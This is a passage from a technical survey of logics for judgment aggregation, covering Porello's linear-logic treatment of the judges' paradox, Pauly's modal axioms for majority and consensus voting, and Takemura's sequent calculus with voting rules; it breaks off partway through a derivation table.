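The rule need not be a dictatorship, because it may copy different members on different occasions. For example, it could copy the member whose answers are closest in total to everybody else's. In the previous section's court of seven, the group would adopt the judgments of the three judges who accept p, q and p∧q, as it does under the distance-based rule. Such a rule preserves every inference that all the members respect, and it is easy to compute. But even the closest member may represent the group poorly, for instance when three workers each reject a different premise and a majority supports every premise.

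### Logic inside and outside the vote

This work gives precise but limited support to the comparison between voting rules and rules of inference. Neutrality and a form of monotonicity amount to preserving certain inferences, and the safety results establish which inferences an agenda can contain without rules of a given kind breaking them. But the vote happens outside the logic. A function turns the members' judgments into the group's, and logic is used only afterwards, to test whether the result is consistent. The rule "from 1:φ and 2:φ, infer C:φ" from the first section does not appear as a step in any proof.

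That division of labour is typical of the wider field. *Logic and Social Choice Theory* (Endriss, 2011) describes three areas of research in which formal logic is central: formalizing theorems about voting so that computers may one day reason about them, using formulas to state complicated preferences briefly, and studying the aggregation of judgments on logically connected propositions. In each area, researchers use logic to describe or examine a voting rule defined by other means.

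The auction papers are the exception, and their method could also be used to count votes. Suppose each member who supports p contributes one token v, and a group of three has the premise (v⊗v)⊸c, where c stands for "the group accepts p". Proving c then takes two tokens. The tokens are interchangeable, so the rule is anonymous, and weakening allows c to be proved even when all three members support p. Contraction would make the count wrong by letting a single supporter vote twice. Porello and Endriss did not develop linear logic in this direction together, but Porello later used it to limit what a group may infer from the propositions that win a majority.

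## Porello's group reasoning in linear logic (2012–2018)

Most responses to the court's contradiction change the voting rule or restrict the agenda. In *The Consistency of Majority Rule*, Porello (2012) instead proposed changing the logic to linear logic, which Porello and Endriss had already used for auctions.

In *Logics for Collective Reasoning* (2014), Porello explains why majority voting is worth rescuing. On List and Pettit's view, a group counts as a single agent only if its attitudes are consistent, because one expects contradictory opinions from several people who disagree. If majority voting can't guarantee consistency, many parliaments and committees don't qualify as single agents. Paraconsistent logics, which allow a contradiction without letting everything follow from it, wouldn't help, because the group's judgments would still be inconsistent. Unanimity is also a poor substitute.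 In *Logics for Modelling Collective Attitudes* (2018), Porello imagines three smoke sensors in different parts of a room. If the alarm sounds only when all three detect smoke, it may stay silent because the smoke hasn't reached one of them yet.

### Coalitions as premises

In this approach, a record of the vote becomes part of the proof. Whenever the voting rule accepts a proposition φ, let W be the set of members who accept φ. Porello, in *A Proof-Theoretical View of Collective Rationality* (2013), adds the sequent W ⊢ φ as a non-logical axiom, meaning a starting point for proofs that isn't itself a truth of logic. For the court of three, the important axioms are

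{1,2} ⊢ p,  {1,3} ⊢ q  and  {2,3} ⊢ ¬(p∧q).

The group infers φ if one can prove W₁, …, Wₘ ⊢ φ from the axioms for some list of winning coalitions. Group reasoning is consistent if one cannot prove W₁, …, Wₘ ⊢, with nothing on the right, for any such list. What a group can infer therefore depends on the votes, the voting rule and the logic. Votes are still counted before the proof begins, but the proof shows who supported what.

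Linear logic has two rules for introducing "and", and they treat these records differently:

- from Γ ⊢ φ and Γ ⊢ ψ, infer Γ ⊢ φ&ψ;
- from Γ ⊢ φ and Δ ⊢ ψ, infer Γ, Δ ⊢ φ⊗ψ.

Logicians call & the additive conjunction and ⊗ the multiplicative one. The rule for & requires both conjuncts to follow from the same premises, while the rule for ⊗ combines the premises of the two conjuncts. If the premises are coalitions, the group needs a single coalition that supports both p and q to infer p&q, but only a coalition for p and a coalition for q to infer p⊗q.

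This difference disappears in classical logic because classical logic has weakening and contraction. Given Γ ⊢ φ and Δ ⊢ ψ, weakening extends the premises of both sequents to Γ, Δ, and the rule for & then applies. Given Γ ⊢ φ and Γ ⊢ ψ, the rule for ⊗ yields Γ, Γ ⊢ φ⊗ψ, and contraction merges the two copies of Γ. The two conjunctions are therefore equivalent, and both amount to the ordinary ∧.

### The court's contradiction, step by step

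The following classical proof derives the contradiction from the three votes, treating each coalition as a single premise. The last step uses the cut rule, which lets the conclusion of one proof serve as a premise of another.

| Step | Sequent | Justification |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | {1,2} ⊢ p | vote |
| 2 | {1,3} ⊢ q | vote |
| 3 | {2,3} ⊢ ¬(p∧q) | vote |
| 4 | {1,2}, {1,3} ⊢ p | **weakening**, from 1 |
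| 5 | {1,2}, {1,3} ⊢ q | **weakening**, from 2 |
| 6 | {1,2}, {1,3} ⊢ p∧q | conjunction, from 4 and 5 |
| 7 | {2,3}, p∧q ⊢ | negation, from 3 |
| 8 | {1,2}, {1,3}, {2,3} ⊢ | cut, from 6 and 7 |

In Porello's version of steps 4 and 5, weakening enlarges each coalition to the whole court, giving {1,2,3} ⊢ p and {1,2,3} ⊢ q. The derivation then treats the court as a single body that accepted both propositions, although only judge 1 accepted both.

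Now drop weakening and read ∧ as &. Steps 4 and 5 are no longer allowed, and the rule for & doesn't apply to steps 1 and 2 because their premises differ. The court can still use ⊗ to derive

{1,2}, {1,3} ⊢ p⊗q.

But p⊗q doesn't contradict ¬(p&q). On Porello's reading, p⊗q means that p and q each have a winning coalition, and ¬(p&q) is compatible with this because no single winning coalition supports both.

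Dropping weakening removes the inconsistency only if the conjunction in the judges' third judgment is read additively. If that judgment is ¬(p⊗q), it contradicts p⊗q, which follows from p and q.

Step 8 also has a harmless interpretation, in which each coalition on the left means "a given judge belongs to this coalition". Each axiom is then true according to that judge. For example, if the judge belongs to {1,2}, the judge accepts p. Classical rules preserve this, so step 8 means only that no judge belongs to all three coalitions, which is correct. The problem arises when the court accepts the judgments of all three coalitions as its own.

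The same treatment works for "or". Suppose one judge accepts only p, another accepts only q, and the third accepts neither. The majority accepts p∨q, ¬p and ¬q, which are inconsistent in classical logic. Linear logic has an additive "or", written ⊕, where φ⊕ψ follows from either φ or ψ alone. Without weakening, p⊕q, ¬p and ¬q don't lead to a contradiction.

### Why additive reasoning is always consistent

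These examples are instances of a general theorem about additive linear logic, the part of linear logic whose only connectives are ¬, & and ⊕. This logic has neither weakening nor contraction, and the theorem also requires it to have no symbols for "true" and "false".

Every provable sequent in additive linear logic contains exactly two formulas, as Dominic Hughes and Rob van Glabbeek observed in 2003. One can check this rule by rule:

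- Every proof starts from sequents of the form φ ⊢ φ, which contain two formulas.
- The rules for negation move a formula from one side of ⊢ to the other and add ¬ to it, which leaves the number unchanged.
- To introduce φ&ψ on the right, one needs two sequents that are identical except that one contains φ where the other contains ψ. The result has φ&ψ in that place and is the same length.
- To introduce φ&ψ on the left, one replaces φ or ψ by φ&ψ. The rules for ⊕ mirror those for &.
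- The cut rule joins two sequents and removes one formula from each, leaving 2 + 2 − 2 = 2.

A collection of propositions is inconsistent when the sequent with those propositions on the left and nothing on the right is provable. In additive linear logic, every inconsistent collection therefore contains exactly two propositions. Every agenda written in this logic thus has the median property, and majority voting on it in an odd-sized group is always consistent, because any two majorities share a voter.

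Nehring and Puppe's theorem characterizes the agendas that have this property, and Porello's shows that every agenda has it in additive linear logic. In that logic, a provable sequent with one formula on the right has exactly one on the left, so there are no two-premise inferences, which are the ones that majority voting can violate.

Adding weakening to the logic destroys the result, even if the agenda remains the same:

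1. From p ⊢ p, infer p, q ⊢ p by weakening.
2. From q ⊢ q, infer p, q ⊢ q by weakening.
3. From these two, infer p, q ⊢ p&q.

Weakening makes p&q follow from p⊗q, so one coalition's support for p and another's for q count as a single coalition's support for both. The set {p, q, ¬(p&q)} is therefore minimally inconsistent, and the three judges' votes produce it.

Adding contraction instead is harmless, because contraction can only shorten a sequent. Provable sequents then contain at most two formulas rather than exactly two. For example, p&¬p contradicts itself in additive linear logic only if the proof uses it twice, as in

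p&¬p, p&¬p ⊢.

Contraction reduces this to p&¬p ⊢. The proposition p&¬p still can't win a majority if every member is consistent. Contraction also makes p⊗q follow from p&q. This causes no trouble either, because a coalition that supports both propositions supports each of them.

The theorem extends to any quota above half the group, but not much further. With a quota of one vote, a group divided over p accepts both p and ¬p. The previous section's rule, which accepts a proposition when at most one of three members accepts it, can still yield ¬p and p&q, which contradict each other in additive linear logic too.

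The theorem provides a way around one more impossibility result. Dietrich and List showed in 2009 that, when members need only be consistent, the only rules on many agendas that treat acceptance and rejection symmetrically and always give consistent results are dictatorships. Majority voting in an odd-sized group is symmetrical, and its results are always consistent by the standard of additive linear logic. In an article on non-classical logics, Porello states this consistency result for every symmetrical rule, which is too strong. Accepting whatever fewer than half the members accept is also symmetrical, but in a group of three it is the rule that yields ¬p and p&q, which are inconsistent.

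### Robust consistency

Linear logic has no weakening rule, so a proof must use every premise. Under the usual definition of consistency, adding an irrelevant proposition can therefore make an inconsistent set consistent. Suppose the court reads "and" as ⊗, so that its three majority judgments p, q and ¬(p⊗q) are inconsistent. If the judges also vote on whether it is raining, the majority must accept either "it is raining" or its negation, which adds a fourth proposition unrelated to the case. No proof of a contradiction uses all four propositions, so the usual definition counts the enlarged set as consistent.

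Porello therefore requires robust consistency, meaning that a judgment set and all its subsets must be consistent. The court with the extra vote fails this test because its judgments still include the inconsistent subset p, q and ¬(p⊗q). In a logic with weakening, such as classical or intuitionistic logic, consistency and robust consistency are equivalent, since an inconsistent subset makes the whole set inconsistent.

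The members must also be robustly consistent. Suppose three members, who may leave questions open, all accept p and ¬p, and each also accepts one unrelated proposition that the others don't. Each member's judgments are consistent by the usual definition, but the majority accepts only p and ¬p, which is a contradiction.

This affects the significance of the theorem about additive linear logic. In that logic, any set of three or more propositions is consistent by the usual definition, even {p, ¬p, q}. Robust consistency rules out this example, but it requires only that no two members of such a set contradict each other. This requirement is stronger than never accepting a proposition together with its own negation, since it also excludes accepting both p&q and ¬p, but it is much weaker than classical consistency, which requires that all the group's judgments can be true together. The 2013 definition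 of group reasoning already included the robust standard, because it forbids deriving a contradiction from any list of winning coalitions.

### Intuitionistic, ordered and relevant reasoning

Many logics are weaker than classical logic, but weakness alone doesn't make majority voting consistent. Porello's results for the main ones are as follows.

| Logic | How it differs from classical logic | Is majority voting consistent on every agenda? |
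|---|---|---|
| Intuitionistic logic | p∨¬p is not a logical truth | no |
| Lambek calculus | no weakening or contraction, and the order of premises matters | no |
| Linear logic with both kinds of connective | no weakening or contraction | no |
| Multiplicative linear logic | as above, but without & and ⊕ | no |
| Additive linear logic | as above, but without ⊗ and its relatives | yes |
| Additive linear logic with weakening | no contraction | no |
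| Additive linear logic with contraction | no weakening | yes |
| Relevant logic R | no weakening | no |
| Additive part of R | no weakening, only ¬, & and ⊕ | yes |

Intuitionistic logic keeps the weakening rule for premises. It defines ¬φ as "φ implies an absurdity", so p, q and ¬(p∧q) still lead to an absurdity in two steps. The legal contradiction therefore doesn't rely on p∨¬p, and a group that reasons only from positive evidence can still reach it.

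Joachim Lambek designed the Lambek calculus in 1958 to analyse the grammar of sentences, where word order matters. A group could use it for decisions it takes in sequence. A rule that applies to a group that accepted q and then p doesn't apply to one that accepted p first. But the three judges still produce the usual contradiction if they vote on p, then q, and finally the denial of "p and then q".

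Dropping weakening is not enough. Multiplicative linear logic has no weakening, but its rule for ⊗ still lets one infer p⊗q directly from the two premises p and q.

Relevant logics drop weakening because relevant logicians want the antecedent of a conditional to contribute to the conclusion. In classical logic, if p is true, then "if q then p" is true for every q, even if q is unrelated to p, which they find absurd. The system R is close to linear logic with contraction, and also lets & distribute over ⊕. Porello argues that neither contraction nor distribution increases the number of formulas in a proof, so majority voting remains consistent for the additive part of R. Majority voting can still be inconsistent for the full system, which contains ⊗, in the same way as for full linear logic.

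Small changes to the connectives can undo the result. In the logic of bunched implications, which is used in computer science, the additive conditional works like the intuitionistic one. This makes p, "if p then q" and ¬q jointly inconsistent, and majority voting may accept all three.

In the logics that fail, the median property still makes an agenda safe if the members are robustly consistent. For intuitionistic logic and the Lambek calculus, Porello also proves the converse. Let Z be a minimally inconsistent collection of at least three propositions, including φ and ψ. Suppose a group has n members, where n is odd and at least three. Let (n−1)/2 members accept everything in Z except φ, let another (n−1)/2 accept everything except ψ, and let the last member accept only φ and ψ. Each proposition in Z then has a majority, although no member accepts all of Z.

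This profile works because the members may leave questions unanswered. Porello requires complete judgment sets for linear logic, which leaves a gap in the proof of the converse, because one can't always fill in the missing answers. For example, without contraction, p&¬p is consistent by itself but contradicts both p and ¬p, so a member who accepts it can't accept either one.

### Classical members, additive group

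Porello's most useful proposal is to use different logics for the members and the group, since it would be a lot to ask judges to reason in additive linear logic. The judges reason classically, as in List and Pettit's theorem, and the court votes by majority. Porello then translates the accepted propositions, replacing each ∧ with & and each ∨ with ⊕, and applies additive linear logic only to the translations.

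To prove consistency, suppose the translations of two accepted propositions contradict each other in additive linear logic. Anything provable in that logic is also provable in classical logic once & and ⊕ become ∧ and ∨ again, so the original propositions contradict each other classically. The two majorities share a member, whose judgments would then be classically inconsistent. The court's translated judgments are also complete, because majority voting in an odd-sized group settles every question. All of List and Pettit's conditions on the voting rule still hold, and only the group's standard of consistency is lower.

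The logics can't be swapped, with members reasoning in additive linear logic and the group in classical logic. Such members may accept p, q and ¬(p&q), since no two of these contradict each other. If they all do, even a unanimous vote gives a classically inconsistent result.

After the vote, the court may safely reason in full linear logic, including ⊗. Any contradiction would have to come from the accepted propositions, which are all additive, and full linear logic proves nothing new about purely additive propositions. The court can therefore add p⊗q to its judgments. It can't add the weakening rule to its logic, because weakening would turn p⊗q into p&q.

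### Transitivity with one majority or two

In the preference example from the first section, Ann and Bob accept a≻b, Ann and Chloé accept b≻c, and Bob and Chloé reject a≻c. Porello sketches two ways to state transitivity as a non-logical axiom:

- additive: (a≻b) & (b≻c) ⊢ a≻c;
- multiplicative: (a≻b) ⊗ (b≻c) ⊢ a≻c.

With the multiplicative axiom, the group combines the votes of two coalitions and derives a≻c, which contradicts the majority vote against it. The additive axiom applies only if one winning coalition supports both a≻b and b≻c. Ann is the only voter who accepts both, so the group can't derive a≻c. The additive axiom contains just two formulas, so adding it to additive linear logic preserves the count the theorem depends on.

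The group's preferences are then consistent by this standard, but they still form a cycle, so whichever option the group chooses, a majority prefers another one. A judgment set that doesn't correspond to any ranking is of little use to a group that has to choose, so here additive logic describes Condorcet's problem more precisely but doesn't solve it.

### Combining premises from different majorities

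An obvious objection is that this consistency comes from forbidding the group to reason. A court that finds a contract and a breach should be able to draw the legal consequence, even if different judges support the two findings. Pettit's case for the premise-based procedure depends on groups reasoning this way. In additive linear logic, the members do all the real inference. The group never concludes anything that some majority does not already accept, because if one can prove W ⊢ φ, then every member of W is committed to φ.

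Additive linear logic blocks some inferences even when a single majority accepts all the premises. Suppose one majority accepts both p and "if p then r", which is written ¬p⊕r in additive linear logic. The group can infer p&(¬p⊕r), but r doesn't follow from this. This does no harm if r is on the agenda, because everyone in that majority votes for r anyway. Otherwise, the group misses a conclusion that a majority of its members would accept.

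In *Logics for Modelling Collective Attitudes*, Porello answers the objection by letting the group combine premises from different majorities, but only with ⊗. The example is *Arizona v. Fulminante*, a US Supreme Court case, reduced to three of the nine justices. The trial must be revised (r) if the confession was coerced (p) and affected the outcome (q). The three justices vote on p, q and p∧q like our judges, and two of them reject r. The result depends on how one writes the legal doctrine, using the linear "if", ⊸:

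| Legal doctrine | What the court needs in order to infer r | Result |
|---|---|---|
| (p&q)⊸r | one majority that accepts both p and q | the vote against r stands |
| (p⊗q)⊸r | a majority for p and a majority for q | the court infers r |

The additive doctrine leads to the same verdict as the conclusion-based procedure, and the multiplicative one to the same verdict as the premise-based procedure. Classical logic can't distinguish the two doctrines. If the court adopts both and keeps the justices' votes on r, it accepts and rejects r at once, which is the original contradiction.

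To get the premise-based result, Porello treats (p⊗q)⊸r as a "collective constraint", a rule for the court's reasoning that the justices don't use in reaching their individual judgments. The justices may vote on whether to adopt the constraint, but r is no longer on their agenda. They vote on the remaining propositions, and the court then derives r.

The reply answers the charge that the group may not combine premises at all, but consistency is no longer guaranteed in general. For arbitrary constraints that use ⊗, Porello has to assume that the translated agenda and the constraints together have the median property. This example meets that condition only because r is off the agenda. If the justices also voted on r, the court would accept p, q, (p⊗q)⊸r and ¬r, which are inconsistent. A group that draws its own conclusions therefore needs the kind of restriction that additive logic was supposed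 to make unnecessary.

The choice between & and ⊗ is the familiar choice between the two procedures. Linear logic makes the choice explicit and shows that a court can't adopt both, but it gives no reason to prefer either doctrine. Porello notes that the additive doctrine requires more cohesion from the group, since the same majority must accept both premises, though whether a court owes the defendant that much cohesion is a legal question.

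Porello develops this into a family of logics for beliefs, actions and obligations, all of which the Fulminante case involves: if the court believes p and q, it is obliged to bring about a revision of the trial. Write B(C, φ) for "coalition C believes φ". Beliefs then combine in two ways:

- B(C, φ) & B(C, ψ) ⊸ B(C, φ&ψ);
- B(C, φ) ⊗ B(D, ψ) ⊸ B(C⊔D, φ⊗ψ).

Here C⊔D joins the coalitions but counts twice anyone who belongs to both. If {1,2} believes p and {1,3} believes q, the combined coalition is {1,1,2,3}. The ordinary union {1,2,3} would lose the information that judge 1 contributed to both majorities. Actions and obligations combine in the same ways. With only the additive principles, majority voting is again always consistent.

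These logics assign each belief to the coalition that supports it, so they treat the court as several overlapping believers. To describe the court as one agent, G, Porello lets G believe whatever any winning coalition believes. G then can't combine beliefs additively, because it would infer p&q from p and q while also believing ¬(p&q). G can still combine them multiplicatively and believe p⊗q, which avoids this contradiction.

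This is the least convincing part of the proposal. For the coalitions, the difference between p&q and p⊗q is clear because it depends on whether one majority or two support the parts. G's own beliefs contain no majorities. G believes that there was coercion and that it affected the outcome, but refuses to accept p&q. The justices who voted for ¬(p∧q) meant that at least one of the two conditions was false, whereas the translation turns their vote into a claim compatible with both being true. A logic for G would need some other account of what ¬(p&q) means, and Porello leaves the further principles governing G's attitudes to future work.

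## Voting as a step in a proof (2004 to the present)

In Porello's calculus the votes are axioms, so they are counted before a proof begins. Other logicians include voting in the logic itself. Some add an operator meaning "the group accepts" and work out which principles it obeys. Takemura (2021), in *Logic and Majority Voting*, goes further and adds a rule for inferring what the whole group accepts from what a majority accepts.

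### An operator for "the group accepts"

In 2004 Eric Pacuit and Samer Salame added a majority operator to modal logic. They started from graded modal logic, which can express that a proposition is true in more than a given number of accessible worlds. In *Majority Logic and majority spaces in contrast with Ultrafilters*, Salame describes the new operator W as "at least half of the accessible worlds". If each world represents one voter's opinions, Wφ means that at least half the voters accept φ. With infinitely many worlds, one first has to define what counts as half.

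Pauly (2007), in *Axiomatizing collective judgment sets in a minimal logical language*, uses a much simpler language without accessible worlds. Here □φ means that the group accepts φ, where φ is any formula of propositional logic. Formulas can combine such statements with "not" and "and", but cannot nest one □ inside another or mention who voted for what. For the court, □p∧□q means that the premise-based procedure leads to liability, and □(p∧q) means that the conclusion-based procedure does.

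Ordinary logic applies outside the □ but not inside it. A court cannot both accept and not accept p, so □p∧¬□p is a contradiction. But □p, □q and □¬(p∧q) can all be true together, so the language can describe an inconsistent court without contradiction.

Pauly compares the principles that hold for □ under majority voting with those that hold under consensus voting (the unanimity rule of earlier sections). In the table, ⊤ stands for a logical truth and ⊥ for a contradiction.

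| Principle | Consensus | Majority |
|---|---|---|
| E: □φ ↔ □ψ, if φ and ψ are logically equivalent | yes | yes |
| M: □(φ∧ψ) → (□φ∧□ψ) | yes | yes |
| C: (□φ∧□ψ) → □(φ∧ψ) | yes | no |
| N: □⊤ | yes | yes |
| D: ¬□⊥ | yes | yes |
| S: □φ → ¬□¬φ | yes | yes |
| □φ ∨ □¬φ | no | in odd-sized groups |
| T: equal totals (explained below) | no | yes |

E and M are enough for every inference from a single premise. If φ entails ψ, then φ is equivalent to φ∧ψ, so □φ gives □(φ∧ψ) by E and □ψ by M. C adds the inferences that need several premises. M also guarantees that if a court would find the defendant liable under the conclusion-based procedure, it would do so under the premise-based one. The converse needs C, which fails for the three judges.

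Pauly proves that E, M, C, N and D completely describe consensus voting, meaning that any set of group judgments that satisfies them could result from a consensus vote if the group is large enough. Three judges are too few when there are two atomic propositions, because there are four possible combinations of opinions and three judges cannot hold all four. At least one combination therefore has no supporters, and the court unanimously rejects it, which the axioms do not require. In the original court, no judge holds that p and q are both false.

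For majority voting the axioms are E, M, S and T. T concerns two lists of propositions, φ₁, …, φₖ and ψ₁, …, ψₖ, that contain the same number of true propositions whatever the facts are. Each voter therefore accepts the same number from each list, so both lists receive the same total number of votes. According to T, if at least half the voters accept each φ and at most half accept each ψ, then every vote is a tie.

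T excludes some contradictions that the other axioms do not exclude. One example uses the statement "A was one of exactly two burglars" and the same statement about B, C and D. Any two of the four can be true together, but no three can. Each voter accepts at most two, so a group of n casts at most 2n votes for them. Four majorities would need more than 2n votes, so the group cannot accept all four. It can accept three, because three majorities only need more than 1.5n votes, and three such statements produced the court's contradiction.

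To prove that the axioms suffice, Pauly treats every row of the truth table as a possible voter and looks for weights such that the group accepts a proposition exactly when the rows that make it true have more than half the total weight. A theorem by William Zwicker shows that T guarantees such weights exist. They can be whole numbers, so a row of weight four becomes four voters with identical opinions. The resulting group may be enormous. The axioms must also include N, because E, M, S and T alone permit a group that accepts nothing, not even a logical truth.

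These axioms describe single outcomes rather than voting rules. Any consistent and complete set of judgments satisfies Pauly's axioms for dictatorship, even if the group has no dictator, since one person could hold exactly those views. In this language, a court that happens to agree on everything is indistinguishable from one in which judge 1 decides everything. The dictatorship theorems of earlier sections are much stronger because they cover how a rule behaves on every profile.

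### Reasoning about whole voting rules

To state those theorems in a formal language, one must be able to compare profiles. In 2007 Ågotnes, van der Hoek and Wooldridge, in *Reasoning about Judgment and Preference Aggregation*, proposed a logic in which each formula describes an aggregation rule, a profile and one proposition from the agenda. The symbol 1 means that member 1 accepts the proposition, and σ means that the group does. Majority voting among three judges is then

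σ ↔ (1∧2)∨(1∧3)∨(2∧3).

Two modal operators express "for every profile" and "for every proposition on the agenda". Putting both in front of the formula turns it into a definition of majority voting. The logic considers only rules whose results are complete and consistent, and no such rule can satisfy this definition on the court's agenda. The negation of the full formula is therefore a theorem of the logic for that agenda. Arrow's theorem and Condorcet's paradox likewise become formulas that can be derived from axioms. Although the language has few symbols, Ågotnes and colleagues show that checking whether a formula is true of a given rule can be as hard as solving a series of NP-hard problems.

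A completeness theorem shows that a derivation of Arrow's theorem exists without supplying one. *A Syntactic Proof of Arrow's Theorem in a Modal Logic* (Cinà and Endriss 2015) gives a derivation for a version of the theorem in which the group chooses one winner instead of a ranking. Atomic propositions in its language have the form "voter i prefers x to y" or "x wins". The formula ◇_C φ means that the voters in C could make φ true by changing their ballots while everyone else's stay the same. Axioms ensure that each voter's preferences are transitive, that every voter can submit any ranking, and that each profile has exactly one winner.

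One can write any voting rule in this language as a list of implications, one for each profile, of the form "if these are the ballots, then x wins". With three voters and three options, the list has 6³ = 216 implications. The derivation doesn't need such a list because the conditions in Arrow's theorem don't mention a particular rule. It has the same form for every number of voters and options, but no single formula covers groups of all sizes. This approach is the most literal treatment of preferences as propositions in the field, because statements about the voters' preferences and the winner serve as ordinary premises and conclusions. But the proof is about a voting rule and doesn't use a vote as one of its steps.

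Novaro, Grandi and Herzig (2018), in *Judgment aggregation in dynamic logic of propositional assignments*, treat the vote as a computer program whose basic instructions make an atomic proposition true or false. For three judges voting on p, the program could make p true if at least two of "judge 1 accepts p", "judge 2 accepts p" and "judge 3 accepts p" are true, and make p false otherwise. One can then prove statements about what is true after the program runs. Novaro and colleagues chose this logic because one can translate it into ordinary propositional logic and check the results with existing software, although the translation may be exponentially longer.

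### Judges before and after the vote

In 2009, Emiliano Lorini and colleagues published a logic of acceptance, which concerns what people accept as members of a group. As the Food Committee, three people may accept that college members eat too much starch, but the same three may not accept it as the Library Committee. In *Reasoning about collectively accepted group beliefs* (2011), Hakli and Negri provide a sequent calculus for this logic and use it to analyse the case of the three judges.

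In this calculus, the court itself accepts majority voting as a set of principles of the form "if judges 1 and 2 both accept φ, then φ", one for each pair of judges and each question. The judges announce their opinions on p and q, and all accept the doctrine that liability requires both. Hakli and Negri derive both verdicts from these premises, which gives the familiar contradiction.

Hakli and Negri propose that a court accept the majority principle only for the propositions it decides to vote on. They acknowledge that the court must still choose between the premise-based and conclusion-based procedures, and that logic cannot determine the choice.

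Hakli and Negri also notice a problem that arises even without compound propositions. The logic of acceptance assumes that when a group accepts φ, each member also accepts φ when acting as a member. That is sensible after a vote, since a dissenting judge has to apply the court's ruling. But in the majority principle, "judge 3 accepts φ" means that judge 3 votes for φ. Suppose the court accepts p by two votes to one, with judge 3 against. Judge 3 then accepts ¬p as a voter and p as a member of the court. The logic has only one operator for both, so one split vote makes judge 3 inconsistent. They conclude that one should model either how a group forms its view or what follows from that view, but not both, unless the logic has separate operators for acceptance before and after the vote.

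### Sequents that belong to groups

Takemura attaches a group of people to each sequent. The expression Γ ⊢_A Δ means that the members of A accept that the premises Γ entail at least one of Δ. The basic system, "logic with groups", contains no voting. Its axioms include the members' opinions on the atomic propositions, which for the court are

⊢₁₂ p,  p ⊢₃,  ⊢₁₃ q  and  q ⊢₂.

The subscript 12 stands for the group of judges 1 and 2. The axiom p ⊢₃ means that judge 3 rejects p. Two other kinds of axiom are p ⊢₁₂₃ p, which everyone accepts, and the empty sequent for the empty group.

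The main rules are as follows, without the extra premises and conclusions that Takemura's full versions may carry along.

| Rule | From | Infer | For the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunction on the right | ⊢_A φ and ⊢_B ψ | ⊢ φ∧ψ | A∩B |
| Conjunction on the left | φ ⊢_A | φ∧ψ ⊢ | A |
| Negation | φ ⊢_A | ⊢ ¬φ | A |
| Cut | ⊢_A φ and φ ⊢_B | ⊢ | A∩B |
| Merge | ⊢_A φ and ⊢_B ψ | ⊢ φ, ψ | A∪B |
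| Subgroup | ⊢_A φ | ⊢ φ | any part of A |

Without the groups, these are ordinary rules of classical logic, and the system also has weakening and contraction. The groups record who accepts the conclusion. Judges 1 and 2 accept p, and judges 1 and 3 accept q, so the conjunction rule gives ⊢₁ p∧q, because only judge 1 accepts both.

The merge rule lets people reach the same conclusion for different reasons. From ⊢₁₂ p we can derive ⊢₁₂ p∨q, and from ⊢₁₃ q we can derive ⊢₁₃ p∨q. Merging these and contracting the two copies of p∨q gives ⊢₁₂₃ p∨q, so the system can derive that the judges agree on p∨q without anyone voting on it. An earlier system by Asma Belhadi and colleagues also attaches groups to propositions but has no merge rule. Takemura notes that in that system only people who accept every premise of a proof can accept its conclusion, which makes the judges' paradox hard to express.

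Uniting groups can lead to inconsistent judgments. Suppose all three judges accept p and reject q. Then q ⊢₁₂₃ holds, and p ⊢ holds trivially for the empty group. If reasoning by cases united the two groups, it would give p∨q ⊢₁₂₃, so all three judges would reject p∨q while accepting p. Takemura therefore requires the same group to accept both cases.

In this system one can prove ⊢_A φ exactly when every member of A accepts φ, because a judge's opinions on the atomic propositions settle all the others. The system is also consistent, meaning that ⊢₁₂₃ with nothing on either side has no proof. Takemura shows this by first proving that every provable sequent has a proof without the cut rule. The important case is a cut on an atomic proposition p. No judge both supports and opposes p, so the cut produces a sequent for the empty group, which is already an axiom.

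Without the cut rule, no rule removes a proposition completely, so a proof of ⊢₁₂₃ would contain no propositions. It would have to start from the axiom for the empty group, and no rule could then add members to that group.

### Adding a rule for majority voting

Takemura's voting rule is short. Let N be the whole group and n its size, which must be odd. If A has more than n/2 members, then

from Γ ⊢_A Δ, infer Γ ⊢_N Δ.

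With no limit on where a proof may use this rule, the three judges' votes lead to a contradiction. Takemura derives it for a similar profile with the propositions p, p→q and q. For the court, the derivation can go like this:

| Step | Sequent | Justification |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ⊢₁₂ p | axiom |
| 2 | ⊢₁₃ q | axiom |
| 3 | q ⊢₂ | axiom |
| 4 | p ⊢₃ | axiom |
| 5 | p∧q ⊢₂ | conjunction on the left, from 3 |
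| 6 | p∧q ⊢₃ | conjunction on the left, from 4 |
| 7 | p∧q ⊢₂₃ | merge and contraction, from 5 and 6 |
| 8 | ⊢₁₂₃ p | **vote**, from 1 |
| 9 | ⊢₁₂₃ q | **vote**, from 2 |
| 10 | ⊢₁₂₃ p∧q | conjunction on the right, from 8 and 9 |
| 11 | p∧q ⊢₁₂₃ | **vote**, from 7 |
| 12 | ⊢₁₂₃ | cut, from 10 and 11 |

Steps 5 to 7 show that the verdict is negative because judge 2 rejects q and judge 3 rejects p. In step 10, the conjunction rule still intersects the two groups, but voting has already replaced both with the whole court, so the result no longer shows that only judge 1 accepts both p and q. Dropping weakening keeps the two majorities apart in Porello's calculus, but it would not help here, because no step needs weakening and the vote itself removes the difference between the majorities.

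The same rules give a contradiction even without p∧q:

1. By voting, infer ⊢₁₂₃ p from ⊢₁₂ p.
2. Cut this with p ⊢₃. The result is ⊢₃, which means that judge 3 is in contradiction.
3. In the same way, use the vote on q to derive ⊢₂.
4. Merge these to get ⊢₂₃.
5. By voting, infer ⊢₁₂₃.

This derivation uses no connection between p and q, so it would still work if q were "it is raining". Majority voting on two unrelated propositions is always consistent. The unrestricted voting rule is therefore much stronger than majority voting, and its inconsistency is not just another form of the judges' paradox.

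For a given profile, the unrestricted system is consistent only if a majority of the members give the same answers on all the atomic propositions. Everyone who loses a vote on an atomic proposition ends up in contradiction, as judge 3 did. If they form a majority, the voting rule extends the contradiction to the whole group. Otherwise, the remaining members are a majority with identical opinions. Every other majority shares a member with them, so voting never leads to anything they reject.

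The cause is the problem Hakli and Negri found in the logic of acceptance. Before the vote, ⊢₁₂₃ p means that each of the three judges accepts p. Afterwards it should mean only that the court accepts p, but the other rules still apply to it as if it were a statement about judge 3. A separate label for the court, like the C in the first section's "C:φ", would prevent the five-step contradiction but not the longer one, because the court's own judgments p, q and ¬(p∧q) would still conflict.

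### Voting only on the axioms

Takemura avoids these contradictions by restricting where a proof may use the vote, and had already used an inference system with voting to analyse the premise-based and conclusion-based procedures in a Japanese article, *Majority voting and logical reasoning* (2020). In one of the restricted systems, the group votes only on the axioms. If a majority accepts an atomic proposition p, the axiom is ⊢_N p, and if a majority rejects it, the axiom is p ⊢_N. These axioms replace the members' individual opinions, and everything after them is classical reasoning. For the court:

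| Step | Sequent | Justification |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ⊢₁₂₃ p | vote on an axiom |
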